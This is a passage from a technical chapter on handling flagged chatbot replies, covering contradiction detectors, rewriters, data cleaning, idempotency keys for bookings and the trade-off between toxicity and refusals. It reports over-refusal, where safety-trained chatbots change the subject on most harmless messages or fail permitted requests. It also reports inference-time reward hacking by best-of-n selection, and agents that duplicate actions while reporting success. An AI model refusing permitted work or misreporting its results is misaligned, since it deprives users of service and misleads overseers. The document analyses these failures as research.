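The detector's count is so low because the same detector chose the replies, and the contradictions that remain are mainly ones it misses. Suppose that 32 of 100 candidates are contradictions, and the detector catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the 68 good ones. That leaves 68 unflagged candidates, of which 60 are good and 8 are contradictions. If the system sends only unflagged replies, the detector would count no contradictions among them, when the true rate is about 12%.

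The actual result was worse than in this example, perhaps because candidates for the same turn are related. If a contradiction depends on the user's question, the pairwise detector may miss it in every candidate. Nie and colleagues warn that their detector's figures in this test are too optimistic. An operator should measure the improvement with human judges, or at least with a detector that was not used to choose the reply.

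This problem is called the *winner's curse*, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses it mathematically for systems that pick the highest-scoring of several outputs. A reply can get the highest score because it is good or because its score is too high, and drawing more candidates makes an overrated one more likely. The true quality of the chosen reply can therefore rise at first and then fall as the number of candidates grows, a pattern that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also describes. An operator could reduce the risk by sending the most probable reply that passes the filter rather than the one with the best filter score.

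Sometimes every candidate reply is bad, so a filter has no good one to choose. In *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) asked chatbots questions such as "Aren't you in South Carolina?" after the chatbot had supposedly said it was in North Carolina. With beam search, all ten candidates contradicted the earlier statement for about 8% of these questions even with the best model, and for 23% with the largest BlenderBot in the test.

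When the same BlenderBot generated candidates by random sampling, fewer than 1% of lists had no consistent candidate. But only 46% of the candidates in the remaining lists were consistent, so the system relied more on its detector to find them.

When a chatbot is carrying out a task, replacing a flagged reply with another candidate can turn a false alarm into a real error. Suppose Maya has moved her booking from 19:00 to 19:30, and the detector wrongly flags "Your table is at 19:30". The candidate "Your table is at 19:00" passes because it agrees with the earlier statement, so the system replaces a correct confirmation with a false one. Any replacement therefore needs the same check against the record as the original reply.

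### Generating again

If there are no other candidates, the system can ask the model for a new draft and check that. When each draft has an independent probability *p* of being bad, the probability that *k* drafts in a row are all bad is

P(all bad) = pᵏ

If 3% of drafts are bad, two in a row will be bad about once in 1,100 turns. But some messages are much more likely to provoke a bad draft. If a message has a 90% chance of provoking one, ten drafts in a row will all be bad 35% of the time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *SAFECONV*, warn that a chatbot can keep giving unsafe replies to such a message endlessly. The software therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

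The documentation for current models gives the same advice. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, which covers requests stopped by the company's safety classifiers, says that resending a request to the same Claude model usually brings another refusal, and recommends trying a different model.

False alarms can also keep the loop going. If a word list blocks "Your Bloody Mary is on its way", every accurate new draft will contain the name of the drink. The loop ends only when the model happens to leave out the name or the software stops retrying.

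When a reply is flagged in ordinary chat, the software can run the whole turn again. During a booking, the turn may include a tool call that has already reserved a table, so the software should keep the result of that call and regenerate only the reply.

### Canned replies and rewriting in chat

A canned reply is quick and predictable, and Amazon's cloud service offers it as the standard response to a flagged message. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the service can block the content and show a fixed message instead. It can also mask only sensitive details, such as names and email addresses, rather than blocking the whole message.

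In chat, replacing a flagged reply with a canned one takes the conversation off topic. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says that Bill ate their donut and that they are going to punch him. The chatbot calls the user a fool and says there's no need to go to war over something so trivial. A canned reply suggests talking about cats. A rewritten reply keeps the advice but calls the user too impulsive instead of a fool.

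Training a *rewriter*, a model that turns a bad reply into an acceptable one, normally requires many pairs of bad and good replies. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, tried to avoid the cost of writing them. Their method, TEMP, relies on the observation that in many collections, most replies on a given topic are harmless and the unsafe ones are unusual. It works in four steps:

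1. It groups replies by context. In chat, these are replies to similar messages. In task dialogues, they are replies that do the same thing, such as giving a phone number and asking about price.
2. It divides each of these groups by content. In chat, sentences with similar meanings go together. In task dialogues, only identical sentences do, because the same sentences recur often.
3. For each original reply, it picks a replacement from the same context, favouring the largest content groups.
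4. It trains a small language model to turn the original into the replacement.

TEMP doesn't need a person to write better replies. The full method doesn't need labels for safe and unsafe replies either, though in one version a toxicity classifier first removes unsafe replies from the training data and selects which of the chatbot's replies to rewrite.

Liang and colleagues compared this version with canned replies on the dataset by Sun, Xu and colleagues that the LED chapter used to classify unsafe answers. The classifier, labelled BBF in the table, comes from Dinan and colleagues' work on hard cases.

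| Chatbot and treatment | Safety | Engagingness | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, untreated | 54.79 | 65.74 | 0.54 |
| BlenderBot, BBF and canned replies | 64.02 | 41.10 | 0.24 |
| BlenderBot, BBF and rewriting | 57.90 | 68.12 | 0.41 |
| DialoGPT, untreated | 73.51 | 34.74 | 0.26 |
| DialoGPT, BBF and canned replies | 73.42 | 23.46 | 0.21 |
| DialoGPT, BBF and rewriting | 76.89 | 41.23 | 0.24 |

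For BlenderBot, replacing flagged replies with canned ones was safer than rewriting them but less engaging. For DialoGPT, rewriting was both safer and more engaging. Canned replies made DialoGPT a third less engaging and no safer, so the classifier may have flagged many harmless replies and missed unsafe ones.

The engagingness scores need some caution because they come from a classifier trained to recognise positive sentiment, which would naturally score a compliment higher than a neutral change of subject. Several of the published examples suggest that TEMP benefited from this. One user writes that no girl would talk to a loser like them, and the rewritten reply is "I'm not sure, but I do know that you are a good person." TEMP answers an obscene message about a woman by saying almost the same about her. It tells two other users, both angry about something else, that "it is a good idea to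 get it done."

These sentences are cheerful and polite, but they are close to canned replies. A rewriter that learns from the most common replies will tend towards phrases that fit almost anywhere. The effect is milder in the last column, where the rewritten BlenderBot replies had more varied wording than the canned ones but less than the originals.

### Safe alternatives written by people

SafeConv takes the more expensive approach. It contains 160,000 short exchanges from Chinese social media, including 26,847 unsafe replies. Three workers examined each exchange, marked the words that made a reply unsafe, and wrote an alternative that fitted the conversation. They had to avoid answers such as "Ok" that would end the conversation.

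Some of the safe alternatives would still be unsuitable for a business. For example, when someone has lost a wallet, the unsafe reply is "You are really stupid" and the safe alternative is "You are so careless!" This may be an improvement among friends, but a business would need to collect alternatives in its own tone.

Zhang and colleagues trained a rewriter on these pairs and tested it with four chatbots. They gave each chatbot 14,632 messages chosen to provoke unsafe replies, and their checker flagged between 3.0% and 3.4% of the answers. Rewriting reduced the number of answers the same checker flagged by 60% to 68%. Human judges found the new versions about as fluent and coherent as the originals but slightly less informative.

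A rewriter that read only the reply left between 21% and 59% more unsafe replies than one that also read the user's message. In most of the remaining failures, the rewriter either copied the unsafe reply unchanged or removed only part of the problem. For example, it turned "He is such a stupid person" into "He is such a person", which is still rude.

The team then trained the rewriter further, using the checker's score as a reward, and the reduction grew to between 80% and 86%. The human ratings are better evidence of the improvement, because the rewriter had now been trained on the checker's scores. People labelled 92.6% of the original replies in a sample as unsafe, compared with 36.5% after ordinary rewriting and 9.7% after the extra training. The gain was therefore real, unlike most of the gain measured with DECODE's own detector. Zhang and colleagues kept the extra training short and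 penalised the rewriter for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which probably helped.

The 36.5% figure is less reassuring. The team describes the sample as 100 cases that the rewriter had made safe, presumably as judged by the checker. If people labelled those same cases, more than a third of the replies that the checker had passed were still unsafe.

Rewriting also makes sense only if the text has a meaning that isn't toxic, as Dale (2021) points out in *Filtering and paraphrasing toxic utterances in dialogue systems*. The insult "They really are" has no such meaning. In Dale's results, the best English rewriter removed the toxic style in 93% of cases but preserved the meaning in only 65%, and 55% of its outputs were acceptable on all counts. Dale judged filtering more efficient than rewriting for chatbots "so far". Current language models would probably do much better, but their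 output can still be polite but differ in meaning from the original.

Dale adds that in a chat reply, relevance matters more than preserving the original meaning. Maya loses nothing if the assistant planned to praise sunshine and praises rain instead. During a booking, though, the reply has to preserve the original meaning.

### Rewriting during a task

To test TEMP on tasks, Liang and colleagues inserted a marker word into some of the training replies in MultiWOZ and treated every reply with that marker as unsafe. They trained several task chatbots on this data, passed the chatbots' replies through the rewriter, and counted how many still contained the marker. The rewriter worked on delexicalised replies, so it couldn't change details such as phone numbers.

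The table shows results for SOLOIST, one of the chatbots, on the more heavily polluted data. The rewriters differ only in how TEMP chose the replacements used to train them.

| Choice of replacement | Task success | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 69.42% | 2.03% |
| Always from the largest group | 69.16% | 0.29% |
| From a random reply | 67.12% | 2.05% |
| Softmax, which favours larger groups | 67.72% | 4.18% |

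Choosing from the largest group cut unsafe replies by about 85% and lowered task success by only a quarter of a percentage point. This method suits chatbots that carry out tasks because they have few ways to ask questions such as which area a user prefers, so the clean version of a sentence recurs often. Random choice changed almost nothing because it picks unsafe replies as often as they occur in the data.

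The *softmax* rule doubled the unsafe replies. It gives every group a chance that depends on its size:

chance of group i = exp(Nᵢ/T) / Σ exp(Nⱼ/T)

Here *N* is the number of replies in a group, and *T* controls how strongly the rule favours large groups. At a high *T*, all groups have nearly the same chance.

TEMP assumes a safe majority in each context, a stricter condition than having mostly safe replies. There must be at least as many safe groups as unsafe ones, and when both kinds are ranked by size, each unsafe group must be smaller than the safe group of the same rank. Liang and colleagues suggest that the heavily polluted data violated this assumption.

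That could happen if, for example, a context has ten replies, of which six are the same polite question and four are rude, each in different words. They form one polite group and four rude ones. Choosing from the largest group always gives the polite question. With T = 5, softmax gives the polite group a weight of exp(6/5) = 3.32 and each rude group a weight of exp(1/5) = 1.22. The rude groups together have a 60% chance of being chosen, although only 40% of the replies are rude.

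On lightly polluted data, where the assumption was more likely to hold, softmax did slightly better than the largest-group rule, cutting SOLOIST's unsafe replies by 78% compared with 69%. If the most common sentence in a context is rude, the largest-group rule will choose it every time.

The experiment is easier than a real clean-up in one respect, because the team added the marker to sentences whose clean versions were common in the same data. An assistant that learned to be curt from a company's old call transcripts may have no polite versions to imitate.

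Besides task success, these figures measure only politeness. In one published example, a user asks for accommodation, and the chatbot's draft insults the user and says it has "many options". The rewritten version is perfectly polite and says, "I have found 5 hotels for you." The number five wasn't in the draft, so the rewriter must have taken it from common replies in its training data. In another, the user asks for advice on a better length of stay. The draft insults the user and says goodbye, and the rewritten version says goodbye politely, still without answering.

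A rewritten task reply therefore has to go through the record check again, which would catch the invented number of hotels. Comparing the reply with a list of what the user requested would catch the missing advice.

### Asking the user or a member of staff

Asking the user works when the user has the missing fact. If the dialogue state records seven guests but Maya wrote "two", the assistant can ask, "Is that a table for two?" Her short answer corrects the state for the rest of the conversation. The same approach is awkward in chat when a drafted reply is flagged as an insult, because Maya has no missing fact to supply.

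The user can't supply all the information a task needs either. Maya can say what time she wants, but the software has to look up whether her booking is already in the restaurant's database.

The operator's staff can check the records and make an exception, but their time is limited. The filter in the earlier base-rate example would produce about 1,050 flags per 100,000 replies. At one minute each, reviewing them would take more than 17 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless replies. It makes more sense to send flagged small talk to an automatic fallback and reserve staff for tasks with money or a booking at stake.

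Software for building assistants can hand a decision to a person before the assistant acts. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a workflow in which a request to cancel an order pauses the assistant and the software saves its state. Once someone approves or rejects the cancellation, the assistant continues from the same point. The customer has to wait, which may be fine for a refund but not for booking a table ten minutes from now.

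### The booking succeeds and the filter blocks the confirmation

Flagging a task reply causes the most trouble when the assistant has already acted. Suppose Maya accepts Casa Olmo and the assistant sends the booking call. The restaurant's software reserves a table for two at seven and returns a reference number. The model then drafts, "You're booked at Casa Olmo for seven. Try the Bloody Mary!" A word list flags "bloody", so Maya receives the canned reply "Sorry, I can't help with that" even though her table is booked.

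| Moment | What Maya believes | What the dialogue state holds | What the database holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | The assistant is about to book | Her wishes, no booking | No table |
| The call succeeds | She is waiting for an answer | Her wishes and the reference number | One table |
| The filter blocks the reply | The booking failed | The same, unless the software deletes the whole turn | One table |
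| She writes "Please try again" and the assistant repeats the call | She now has a table | One booking, the second | Two tables |

The second booking in the last row can happen if the software deletes the result of the call along with the blocked turn. Maya's wishes are still in the state, but the reference number is gone, so the request looks unfinished and her message looks like a reasonable instruction to book. If she gives up on the assistant instead and phones El Faro, she ends up with tables at two restaurants.

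Deleting a turn is a normal way to deal with a block. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a message that triggers a refusal by its classifiers, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Its sample code clears the whole conversation. A restaurant booking is unlikely to trigger those classifiers, but an operator that copies this code for its own filter could lose the record of a booking.

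Other software changes only part of the history. Strands Agents' *Guardrails* describes a toolkit that by default overwrites the user's message after a block, so that the message won't cause further blocks. It overwrites the assistant's reply only if the developer switches this on. If the history keeps a confirmation Maya never received, the model may later write "As I mentioned, your table is at seven." The stored conversation should contain the words she saw, and the result of the call should be stored separately, where the filter can't delete it.

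In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied a closely related problem, in which an assistant sends a request and loses the answer. Li ran 25,930 trials in simulated services such as payments, email and support tickets, and counted how often assistants carried out the same action twice. When an immediate lookup could show whether the action had succeeded, leading models told to act exactly once almost always checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials, compared with 18% for weaker models.

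The lookup doesn't help if the original request is still on its way. The assistant finds no booking and sends a new request, and then both requests arrive. In this situation, the leading models duplicated the action 56% of the time. Software that automatically repeated failed requests lowered the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the assistant reported completing the task. An output filter that checks only this final message would receive a polite, plausible report of success.

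The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same when the software repeats a request. The booking system recognises the key and doesn't book again. When Li's simulated services accepted a key for every action, the assistants used one in 98% of trials, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the assistant had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it tried again.

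*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that calculate the key from selected details of the request, so the assistant doesn't have to remember it. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the tool returns the first result. For Maya's booking, the details could be her account, the restaurant, the date and the time. "Please try again" would then return the original reference number. She could still book El Faro as well, because that would be a different request. But the key would get in the way if she wanted a second table at Casa Olmo for friends, so the tool would need a way to mark an extra booking as deliberate.

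A key prevents some duplicates, but Maya still doesn't know that she has a table, because the filter blocked the confirmation after the booking was made. Blocking the confirmation doesn't cancel the booking. A check can stop the booking only if it runs before the call, as the guards on tool calls do. Once the call has run, Maya needs to learn the result even if the filter flags the wording. The operator should therefore check actions before they run and always report their results, including failures.

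Common software doesn't guarantee this order. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that checks on the user's message run alongside the model by default to save time, so the assistant may already have used a tool when a check stops the conversation. Developers can make the model wait for the check. A check on the final reply runs later still, and if it triggers, the software stops with an error. Another check runs directly after a tool and can replace its result with a rejection message. If it replaced the result of Maya's booking, even the model would have no sign that the booking had succeeded. OpenAI's guide to human review advises developers to put the validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

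To make sure the result reaches the user, the software can write the confirmation itself from a fixed sentence, such as "[name], table for [people] at [time], reference [reference]". The operator approves the wording once, and the program fills in the values from the result of the call. This also helps when a flag is correct. If the model's draft gives the time as eight o'clock but the database has seven, the filter blocks the draft and Maya still gets the right time. If the model keeps its friendly remark separate, as ACCENTOR's Arranger does, a flag on the Bloody Mary removes only the drink recommendation.

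## Cleaning the training data instead of the replies

Blocking, replacing and rewriting all deal with a bad draft after the model has written it. A developer can also try to make bad drafts rarer by changing the training data. Chat models learn largely from conversations between people on sites such as Reddit and Twitter, and they learn to imitate the insults in those conversations.

### Small talk with a city government

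*自動対話システムの不適切発話の分析とその回避* ("Analysis and Avoidance of Inappropriate Utterance of Dialogue System"), by 新, 坂田 and colleagues (2020), addresses this problem in official assistants, such as those of local governments. People often make small talk with these assistants even though they are built for tasks. The researchers, from Kyoto University and the Japanese messaging app company LINE, examined crowdsourced messages and query logs from real services. They sorted the inappropriate replies into those that were impolite and those that didn't fit the system's role.

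They designed a filter for each class, applied both to conversations from Twitter, and trained a chat model on what remained. This model gave fewer impolite replies than a baseline model. Replies that departed from the role no longer appeared, according to the Japanese abstract, or were "significantly reduced", according to the English one. The weaker claim is safer to rely on because a test can easily miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand replies.

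Three of the four researchers had also worked on assistants that the cities of Amagasaki and Tamba ran on LINE from June 2018. CRIS's *LINE を活用した社会課題解決手法の研究* (2019), a report on that trial from a Japanese research centre and its partners, describes how the assistants replied. They answered questions about city services from a prepared collection, which had about 1,800 entries for Amagasaki and 700 for Tamba, and they answered small talk from a handwritten list. When a Tamba resident wrote that they were hungry, the assistant replied with a stock phrase of sympathy. The resident then asked for a restaurant, and the assistant offered seven topics, including a good lunch and permits for industrial waste disposal.

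A handwritten list is easy to check but covers few remarks. A model trained on Twitter can answer almost anything, but it learns from people who eat, work and hold political opinions, so it might tell the hungry resident, "Me too, I'm off for ramen." A toxicity filter would leave similar sentences in the training data because they are polite. Yet the reply claims a human experience the chatbot can't have, as did the invented roommate that ACCENTOR's filter was meant to remove.

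The fault matters more when the speaker represents a city. If the assistant says the mayor is doing a poor job, residents may take this as an official view or as a scandal. Amagasaki's staff told CRIS that people also asked the assistant about bullying and trouble getting on with others. The staff thought people felt able to ask because it was an AI. About half of all enquiries came outside weekday office hours. A reply such as "I was bullied too, it gets better" would sound kind, but it would be false and might leave the resident without a number to call for help.

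### Which examples to drop

The simplest way to clean the data is to run a toxicity classifier over it and delete what it flags. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried two versions of this at Facebook in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, using the Reddit conversations that BlenderBot learned from. One deleted an example if the classifier flagged either the message or the reply. The other deleted everything by any author with more than 12% of their posts flagged.

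| Training data (400-million-parameter models) | Share of data kept | Replies flagged, Reddit only | Replies flagged, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 15.9% | not reported |
| Flagged examples removed | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Flagged authors removed | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |

Removing authors discarded more than twice as much data but left more toxicity, because many people who are usually polite are sometimes rude. The last column shows the same models after further training on small, clean collections of conversations, which is how developers taught BlenderBot to chat well. After this training, the two methods were about equal. The table has no figure for the unfiltered model at that stage, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of filtering remained.

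Further training on the clean collections had a large effect by itself, but only in polite conversation. In friendly chat, the share of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's replies that the classifier flagged fell from 8.1% to 1.8%. When people tried to provoke the models, however, human judges found 57.2% of replies acceptable before the further training and 55.0% after it. LED's reply generator was similarly made by training a small BlenderBot further on polite conversations about films, so any improvement in its replies may also have disappeared when users provoked it.

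DialoGPT, which was trained on cleaned Reddit data, did no better under provocation, with 52.8% of its replies acceptable. A model trained on data without abuse has no examples of good replies to it. Xu and colleagues add that chat models often copy their input, so such a model may repeat the user's insult.

Developers can also filter out contradictions. *Identifying Untrustworthy Samples* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from film subtitles in which two characters agree that they met yesterday and the next line is "We haven't met." The line may be a lie or belong to a new scene, but a chatbot trained on the subtitles learns it as a normal reply.

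Shen and colleagues score each example on seven qualities, including fluency, relevance and consistency, and delete those with the lowest totals. For consistency, an NLI model estimates the probability that the reply contradicts the conversation:

consistency = 1 − p(contradiction)

total = w₁ × quality₁ + … + w₇ × quality₇

To find the weights *w*, the software tries one set, filters the data, trains a chatbot on the rest, measures how well it does, and uses the result to choose the next set. Because repeating the full training each time would take too long, the team trains one chatbot fully and then adjusts it in each round, making newly kept replies more probable and newly deleted ones less probable.

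They report that chatbots trained on the filtered data gave better replies. However, a fluent, relevant reply that contradicts an earlier one can score well enough on other qualities to stay in the data. The weights also depend on measures such as word overlap with human replies and variety of wording, which don't test for contradictions. An operator who mainly cares about consistency would do better to set a separate limit for it.

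### Training on bad examples

Deleting a bad reply means that the model never learns it, but the model doesn't learn that the reply is bad either. *Unlikelihood training* keeps bad examples and uses them as warnings. In ordinary training, a model adjusts its parameters to make each word of a human reply more probable. If *p* is the probability it gives to the next word, the two kinds of training minimise different quantities:

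ordinary loss = −log p

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a word in a bad reply, the unlikelihood loss is 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11, so training pushes the probability down. Because the probability depends on the conversation so far, the model can learn to avoid "I had the soup" after "I have never eaten anything" and still use the word "soup" when Maya asks what is on the menu.

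*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applies unlikelihood training to contradictions, using replies that people had labelled as coherent or incoherent. The training measurably reduced contradictions. Related versions of the method made chatbots repeat themselves less, copy less from the conversation, and use rare words more often.

The result depends on the labels. A booking assistant trained with Dialogue NLI's labels, which treat changed numbers as contradictions, could become less likely to write "19:30" after "19:00", even when Maya has asked for the change. The same fault would be easier to notice and undo in a filter, because the operator could check which replies it had blocked and raise its threshold.

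Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, use bad examples to reduce toxicity. Their method, LOT, first trains two helper models, one on safe replies and one on toxic replies. It then trains the chatbot to predict human replies while moving towards the safe helper and away from the toxic one:

loss = ξ × ordinary loss − γ × JS(chatbot, toxic helper) + λ × JS(chatbot, safe helper)

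JS, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the next word. It is zero when those probabilities are identical. The other letters are weights that the developer sets. LOT needs the helpers only during training, so it doesn't slow the chatbot down in use.

The team tested LOT on the smallest BlenderBot, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Lower is better for both measures in the table. Perplexity here roughly measures how fluent the replies are.

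| Training | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 3.13 | 14.8 |
| All the conversations, including toxic replies | 2.83 | 15.7 |
| Safe replies only | 1.16 | 8.0 |
| LOT, towards the safe helper only | 1.23 | 7.0 |
| LOT, away from the toxic helper only | 1.27 | 7.7 |
| LOT, both | 0.61 | 7.3 |

Dropping the toxic replies brought most of the improvement. Neither half of LOT did better than that on its own, but together they halved the remaining toxicity. These scores come from an automatic classifier. Human judges also preferred LOT on safety, but they compared it only with the model trained on all the conversations and with another method called Defender, not with the model trained only on safe replies, which came closest to it. The experiment also covered only single exchanges, so it doesn't show how LOT behaves in a longer conversation.

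### Safe replies written into the data

Xu and colleagues' own method, which they call *baked-in* safety, keeps the offensive message in the training data but replaces the reply. In one example, someone calls a man ugly and the original answer is "So are you!" The new answer suggests talking about paddleboarding. The software does this whenever a classifier flags either the message or the reply, and it picks the new subject at random from 1,087 harmless ones. TEMP's rewriter also learns from automatically chosen replacements, but it works on replies the chatbot has already drafted.

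A chatbot trained on cleaned data doesn't need a classifier to check its replies, which saves computing power. Cleaning the data also suits models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove a separate filter. However, developers can improve a separate filter without retraining the chatbot.

To compare the two approaches, the team needed difficult conversations, so they paid crowd workers to chat with several bots for 14 turns and try to provoke offensive replies. Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers catch easily. When the team then advised them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages but got more offensive replies. The team collected 5,784 conversations, used most to train a better classifier, and kept some for testing.

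Three people judged each chatbot's reply in 180 test conversations. Other judges read pairs of friendly conversations, one with the modified chatbot and one with plain BlenderBot, and said which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. A score of 50% means no preference.

| BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters | Acceptable replies under provocation | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in friendly chat |
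|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | – | – |
| Baked-in safety, added by further training | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in safety, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |
| Separate filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Separate filter, trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Filter for sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |

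The second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same classifier. About 157 of 180 replies were acceptable when the classifier ran as a separate filter, compared with 136 when the team used it to prepare training data. The chatbot had learned only a rough imitation of the classifier. A separate filter can also check finished drafts, including those that go wrong in ways the training data didn't cover.

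The filter trained on provocations did best, but it had an advantage because the test conversations came from the same exercise as its training data. Attackers with different methods would probably get more past it.

Only the topic filter on its own was significantly less popular than plain BlenderBot, which suggests that safety measures don't make a chatbot less engaging. But the judges were reading friendly conversations, where the best filter changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, so it had little chance to make them worse. The wording of the safe reply also mattered. When the team trained the model to say an apologetic "I'm not sure what to say" instead of changing the subject, the preference score fell to 40%, a significant loss.

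None of these models had a task to complete. Maya's earlier message about the idiots who kept her waiting also asked to move her table to half past seven. The classifier would probably flag it, and a model with baked-in safety would have learned to answer such messages with an unrelated suggestion, such as one about paddleboarding. To use this method in a booking assistant, the developer would have to write replacement replies that carry out the request and ignore the insult.

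### Rewards instead of fixed replies

In later training methods, the model generates its own replies and learns from a score. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser applied one of these methods to the smallest BlenderBot in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They searched 1.5 million comments for ones that led the model to give a toxic answer, and 14.13% did.

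During training, the chatbot answers a message and three detectors score the answer. Two read the reply alone. If they find nothing, a third reads it together with the conversation, which is meant to catch agreement with a toxic statement. The chatbot then adjusts its parameters to earn a higher reward:

reward = detectors' score − λ × distance from the original chatbot

The second term discourages the chatbot from repeating one strange but inoffensive sentence in reply to every message. Training reduced the share of toxic replies from 24% to 5% on the subset the team analysed. Human judgements are the better test, as with SafeConv's rewriter.

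Villate-Castillo and colleagues modelled their approach on the training of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, in which the reward comes from people's preferences between replies. Developers of current assistants use many variations on this, and some use a model to rate replies against written principles. A preference can reflect much more than toxicity. Someone comparing two answers to Maya's message about the idiots can prefer the one that moves her booking, whereas a toxicity detector scores only how toxic each answer is.

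Crude insults are now rare in ordinary use. In Williams and colleagues' study, for example, an automated grader found about 63 cases of harassment per 100,000 ChatGPT turns. By contrast, 45% of BlenderBot's replies were unacceptable, but people were provoking it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They do show how different the conditions a filter may have to work in can be.

### Refusing harmless requests

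Training can also make a model too cautious. Developers call this *over-refusal* and measure it as the share of harmless requests the model refuses. The usual test uses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

In an early case from Xu and colleagues, a chatbot trained from scratch with baked-in safety almost never changed the subject in friendly chat, but did so in response to 97.2% of Reddit messages. The classifier had flagged only about 30% of Reddit examples, counting both messages and replies. By the classifier's standard, roughly two thirds of all the chatbot's answers on Reddit avoided a harmless message, apparently because it had learned to avoid anything that looked like Reddit.

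The version with further training let the team choose how much weight to give to the safe replies.

| Weight on safe replies | Replies to Reddit messages flagged as toxic | Changes of subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

Each time toxicity fell, the chatbot changed the subject much more often. The team's measure of quality in friendly conversation stayed almost constant, so a developer who tested only friendly conversation would have missed the problem. A restaurant should test its assistant on angry complaints, orders for a Bloody Mary and requests to "kill the booking", as well as on polite requests for a table.

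An operator that rents a model from another company can't retrain it to refuse less, but can change the instructions or choose a different model. If the operator runs its own filter, it can also set the threshold and switch the filter off for confirmations.

The value of a separate filter depends on how many bad replies remain. At ChatGPT's rate of harassment, the filter in the earlier base-rate example would raise about 21 false alarms for every correct flag. When BlenderBot is provoked, 45% of its replies are bad, and the same filter would raise one false alarm for every 61 correct flags. Better training leaves fewer bad replies to catch, but it doesn't reduce the filter's false alarms on good ones.

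Customer-service tests show a similar trade-off for checks on actions. In the airline tasks described earlier, ToolGuard raised the success rate of GPT 5.4, a well-trained model, by about 10 percentage points on forbidden requests but lowered it by about 22 on permitted ones. If 5% of an airline's requests were forbidden and these rates carried over, then for every 1,000 requests ToolGuard would add about 5 successes on forbidden requests and about 210 failures on permitted ones. PolicyGuide raised the success rate on both kinds of request.

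The case for a separate check is strongest when a reply depends on facts that training can't supply. However well a developer cleans the data, the model can't learn from it that Maya moved her table five minutes ago or that Casa Olmo changed its cancellation rule this morning. The assistant has to look these up in current records, and a filter can check its reply against the same records.
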